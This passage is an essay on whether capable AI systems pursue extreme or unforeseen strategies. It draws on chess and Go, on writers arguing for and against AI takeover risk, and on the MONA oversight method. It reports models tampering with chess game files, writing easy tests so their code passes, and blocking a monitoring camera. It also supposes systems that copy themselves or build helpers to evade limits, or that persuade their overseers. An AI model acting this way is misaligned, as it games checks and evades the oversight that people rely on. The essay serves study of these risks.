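AlphaGo's play, like the recorded sounds, is an example of unusual means. The fleet of ordinary boats, which causes a disaster by ordinary means, is just as important for the argument, because people have caused that kind of disaster without AI. The cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed in the early 1990s after decades of ordinary trawling, and someone who watched only for strange actions would have seen nothing wrong.

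Move 37 and AlphaZero's preference for familiar openings are therefore both poor evidence about whether AI systems will produce extreme outcomes.

Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. When Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine, some tampered with the game files, which is closer to knocking the board over. Their tampering is better evidence for the worry than AlphaZero's sacrifices are.

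### Why some writers expect extremes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set the goal would hate. For instance, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. *Edge instantiation* describes a narrower problem and explains why it would happen systematically.

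The explanation uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising one feature of a solution tends to push the features left out of the goal to extreme values. Suppose a system has a tonne of material and scores a point for each smiling face it makes. Faces weighing a kilogram each would score 1,000 points, and faces weighing a gram each would score a million. The goal doesn't specify the size of the faces, so the system can raise its score by making them smaller.

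This argument applies only to features that compete with the goal. The colour of the faces doesn't affect the score, so it could be anything. Whether edge instantiation is dangerous therefore depends on how many of the things people care about use the same resources as the goal. People who worry about AI risk think a great many do, because almost any large project can use more energy and materials.

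The problem may stay hidden while a system is weak, because telling jokes may be its best way to get smiles. *unforeseen maximum*, a companion article, distinguishes this problem from a gap between the options programmers think of and the ones the AI considers. Move 37 shows that such a gap can exist even when the program has exactly the goal its designers intended.

Adding prohibitions may not help much. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a similar unwanted strategy is likely to replace a forbidden one under three conditions:

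- the system searches for actions that achieve some result
- the domain is too rich for people to list all the similar strategies
- people can't specify exactly what they value in that domain

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because anyone can check all the squares, and chess fails the third because winning is exactly defined. The article still uses chess as an example, imagining an early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some mistaken reason. If the programmers forbid that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge. Firms sometimes respond to a new law similarly, by switching to the nearest practice that is still legal.

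The article recommends listing the strategies a system may use instead of the ones it may not. Such a list would exclude draining the bay, but it would still allow fishing with ordinary nets from ten times as many boats unless it also limited scale.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can predict something about where a stronger system's actions will lead, even when they can't predict the actions themselves. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses the chess engine Stockfish 17 as its example. They could not predict its moves against them, but they could easily predict that it would win.

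*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, explains how both can be true. Suppose you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might play, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On every turn you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you should expect Deep Blue to win far more often.

An unexpected move is therefore evidence of insight only if there is already good reason to think that the player chooses well. If you thought a move was bad and Deep Blue plays it, that suggests you underestimated the move, but if RandomBlue plays it, that suggests you were right and the move came up by chance.

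*Belief in Intelligence* gives a simpler example. A passenger can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can confidently predict that they will arrive there. But the passenger knows the destination, just as Lee Sedol knew that AlphaGo was trying to win. If people don't know an AI system's goal, or have described it badly, they could predict only that the system will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

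*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats intelligence as a combination of predicting the world and steering it. Systems that predict well should largely agree about what will happen, but systems that steer well may aim for different outcomes. We therefore can't infer from a program's skill at Go what a skilled system outside Go would aim for. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. That conclusion depends heavily on what such systems would aim for.

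Strong players also don't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position where White has extra pieces but people can easily see a draw, and notes that it is not hard to create positions that humans evaluate better than Stockfish. Yet the engine's rating is about 3700, over 800 points above the human record. The author suggests that an AI could likewise have obvious weaknesses and still win a struggle for control. That seems right as long as its opponents don't know how to exploit those weaknesses, as the ring attack exploited a weakness in KataGo.

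Some sceptics deny that a system's success at a game is evidence that it will pursue goals elsewhere. *Chess bots do not have goals* says nobody has shown that a bot trained to win in a narrow domain will try to win in the real world. A reply in the same discussion says the worry is about a future system whose domain is the real world, and which would be as relentless there as Stockfish is on the board. Chess can illustrate that idea, but it can't show that anyone will build such a system.

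A review in Lawfare says that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Evidence from games is relevant mainly to the second question, and even there only slightly.

### The bounded-search objection

One objection is that real systems may never examine the extreme options. AI Impacts included a version of this in its list of counterarguments, and tree search theory gives it some support. A search takes roughly 1/p simulations to first try a move with prior p. Suppose an extreme plan needs three unusual choices in a row, each with a prior of 1 in 1,000. If nothing looks promising until all three have been made, the search would need about a billion simulations to try the whole plan.

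But if each choice looks good by itself, the search can find the choices one at a time, with about 1,000 simulations for each. Self-play discovers many moves this way. Whether a search finds extreme plans therefore depends largely on whether a series of small improvements leads to them from ordinary ones. In the fishing example, adding boats one at a time leads to an extreme outcome because each boat adds to the catch at first. No such series leads to draining the bay, because a half-built dam would catch no fish.

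A system could also stop searching as soon as it finds an adequate plan. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the adequate plans it might find is extreme, and that extreme plans score highest. A system that takes the first adequate plan will choose an extreme one about once in 10,000 tasks, while a system that compares 10,000 adequate plans and takes the highest-scoring one will choose an extreme plan about 63 per cent of the time. Over a million tasks, the first system would still choose about 100 extreme plans.

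*Edge instantiation* gives two reasons why limiting a system's goal may not prevent extreme outcomes. First, a goal with a maximum score doesn't prevent them if the system maximises its chance of reaching that score. A system told to fill a cauldron may be 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it will still copy itself to refill the cauldron repeatedly if that would raise the probability to 99.99 per cent. Second, extreme outcomes can occur even if only one part of the system optimises hard. The system might accept any adequate plan, but the part that generates plans could favour extreme ones for a separate reason, such as saving disk space.

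A small penalty for effort would solve the first problem in this case. The extra certainty is worth only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a penalty of 0.001 for making copies would outweigh it. People worried about AI risk would reply that this penalty is another imperfect goal. In the article's example, programmers forbid the system to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds small helpers to move it instead.

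Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument against making AI lazy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they write that a lazy person might gladly create a hard-working servant to do everything. They expect that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a "surface patch" that would stop working as the AI became much more capable. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that companies have little reason to sell a lazy product.

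These are predictions, and the servant argument assumes that a capable servant takes little effort to create, but current systems take a great deal. The game experiments also show that restraint does not always make a system worse. AlphaStar became much stronger when its designers penalised it for departing from human play, and so did Diplodocus against human-like opponents. But neither program could modify itself or build a successor, so these results don't show whether restraint would last in a system that could.

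### Sceptics who think the world is not like chess

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) draw reassurance from chess, arguing that AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. In an excerpt they published separately, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, they say that its play mostly agreed with human theory and that experts can usually list the pros and cons that make its moves reasonable candidates. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

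Even a superhuman player can lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage. One estimate, which counts a pawn as worth roughly 200 Elo points, is that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. The estimate is rough because the value of a piece in Elo points depends on how well both sides play. But KataGo's loss to Shin Jin-seo after giving him a two-stone handicap supports the general point.

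They expect something similar in industry. A superintelligent AI asked to improve the world's paperclip production would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metals and large factories close to their suppliers. Its advice would be better than a management consultant's but still recognisable.

Several commenters on the same post disagreed. One pointed out that Go programs had changed human openings much more than AlphaZero changed chess, and that perfect play at noughts and crosses contains no surprises. Richer games might therefore leave more room for unfamiliar strategies, and the real world is richer than any game. Another wrote that AlphaZero found no "hacks" because chess has none, but that living cells show molecular machinery is possible, and a paperclip maximiser would have little reason to ignore it.

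Three games are too few to establish a trend, and ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals did not fall as the program improved. Still, the commenters are right that chess limits what a player can discover, since no player, however intelligent, can find a new piece.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument has a bigger gap. They make a good case that a superintelligent system might use familiar means, but it could still use ordinary factories to turn far too much of the world into paperclips. To rule that out, they would have to show that people would keep enough control over resources to stop it. Their point about head starts is more relevant here than their point about openings.

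In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many tasks where others can judge the finished work, such as designing a bridge or writing software. But they see little evidence that it would have a large advantage in running a company or a country, because long-term plans depend on events that nobody can predict.

AI Impacts gives pinball as an extreme example of such unpredictability. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Nobody, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path much further.

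However, a player can steer toward an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A driver who can't foresee the traffic can still get to the airport by reacting to it. A capable AI could revise its plans in the same way, perhaps faster than people. Barak and Edelman would presumably answer that people can also revise their plans, especially with AI tools, so the AI's advantage might be small.

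They also explain why the training that worked in chess may be less useful elsewhere. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete about 37 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step task but only 0.004 per cent of its attempts at a 1,000-step task, so on the longer task it will rarely get a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could also return to an earlier position and try a different move, which isn't possible in a task like a company merger.

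Their essay predates much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. AI systems can now carry out very long tasks, at least when a computer can check the result, as Claude's session on 3SUM showed. This weakens the argument in mathematics and software much more than in business or politics.

Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They reason that if great intelligence were essential for leading a company, companies would hire cleverer people. But the data cover only the human range, so they can't show what a much wider gap in ability would do. A commenter on the essay objected that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, even if most long-term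 strategies failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They also argue that what matters is power over one's surroundings, and that people gain power by using AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on what people can do:

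| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Computation | Chess |
| The nature of the task | Writing |
| Missing knowledge | Medical research |

Faster thinking helps most with tasks like chess, but Narayanan thinks "most tasks aren't like chess". If he is right, a more capable system often couldn't find a better option, however strange, because nobody has done the experiments that would identify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI will probably have unpredictable effects on society, as cars and social media did. They can therefore accept that familiar tools may lead to outcomes nobody intended. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether people could still correct those outcomes.

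*ai is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, uses the history of chess as a parallel for how their argument may age. Part of that history is relevant to whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines. Barak and Edelman say that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. In chess, at least, the team's advantage was temporary. The comparison with companies and governments is limited, though, because they also have to decide on their goals, while the goal in chess is fixed.

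### Strategies that people can't check

Unusual means could matter even if they usually lead to good outcomes, because people may be unable to tell good means from bad ones. One participant in the discussion *what was so great about move 37* notes that commentators' judgments are normally final because nobody present is a stronger player, but that their rules of thumb stopped working with AlphaGo.

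People can wait to see whether an AI's strange move in Go works, because a lost game does no harm. A company considering an AI's strange investment plan, or a government considering its advice on defence, may get only one attempt. If so, it has to either trust a strategy it doesn't understand or give up the benefits.

Barak and Edelman are fairly optimistic about this, since checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. That is true of mathematical proofs, but a chess move may have no short explanation. Suppose an engine evaluates a queen sacrifice as a forced win in ten moves, and the opponent has three plausible replies each time. Checking this would mean examining 59,049 lines of play. Barak and Edelman use such a sacrifice to illustrate why a company's board would be unwise to follow an AI chief executive blindly.

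People can also learn to understand unfamiliar strategies. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero, and they take this as a sign that researchers should expect to find understandable concepts in a broader range of systems, even ones that learned without human examples. But people who recognise some of a system's concepts may still be unable to check its plan in time.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes having people play chess with advice from programs much stronger than themselves, some trying to help them win and others secretly trying to make them lose. The paper notes that AlphaZero's alien style makes it a useful stand-in for a future general AI, because people are less tempted to think of it as human. But it will seem less alien as players adopt its ideas, so researchers would have to test people on strategies still unfamiliar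 to them.

### Approval one step at a time

MONA, a training method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, gives up some superhuman strategies in return for easier oversight. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows:

credit for a step = reward now + rewards from later steps

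MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good idea:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval of the step

The overseer can think about the distant future, but the system never learns from what its action actually leads to later on. In one of the team's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Here is how the two methods would treat the tests, with invented figures:

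| Tests the model writes | Overseer's approval | Chance that the program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 70% |
| Too easy | 0.3 | 100% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because they lead to a higher reward in the next step. MONA favours the thorough ones, even if the overseer doesn't know that writing easy tests is a form of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training produced this sort of trick and that MONA prevented it. In another of their experiments, a simulated agent learned to block a camera monitoring it when trained the ordinary way, but not when trained with MONA.

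MONA can discourage good moves that an overseer doesn't recognise. An overseer with the instincts of a 2016 professional would probably have given Move 37 a low rating, and a system trained with MONA would have learned not to play it. The loss in performance might be modest in Go, where one KataGo configuration may be mildly superhuman despite a noticeable bias towards human style. It would be much larger in a field where no overseer would recognise any of the good strategies.

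Overseers could use other AI systems to help them judge each step, or adjust their ratings after seeing how earlier plans turned out. Either would recover some of the lost strategies. But if overseers reward whatever seemed to work last time, the system can again benefit from results that only look good.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had argued for a similar approach in the comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He thought nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a badly defined goal and then add prohibitions, and that people should avoid maximising an explicit goal at all. Yudkowsky replied that he expected that systems designed to seek approval would also end up maximising something, once someone worked out the details.

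He identifies a real limit of MONA in his reply. The method removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, but a system can still search for a single step that gets more approval than it deserves. As the system gets better at persuading its overseers, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the step is safe.
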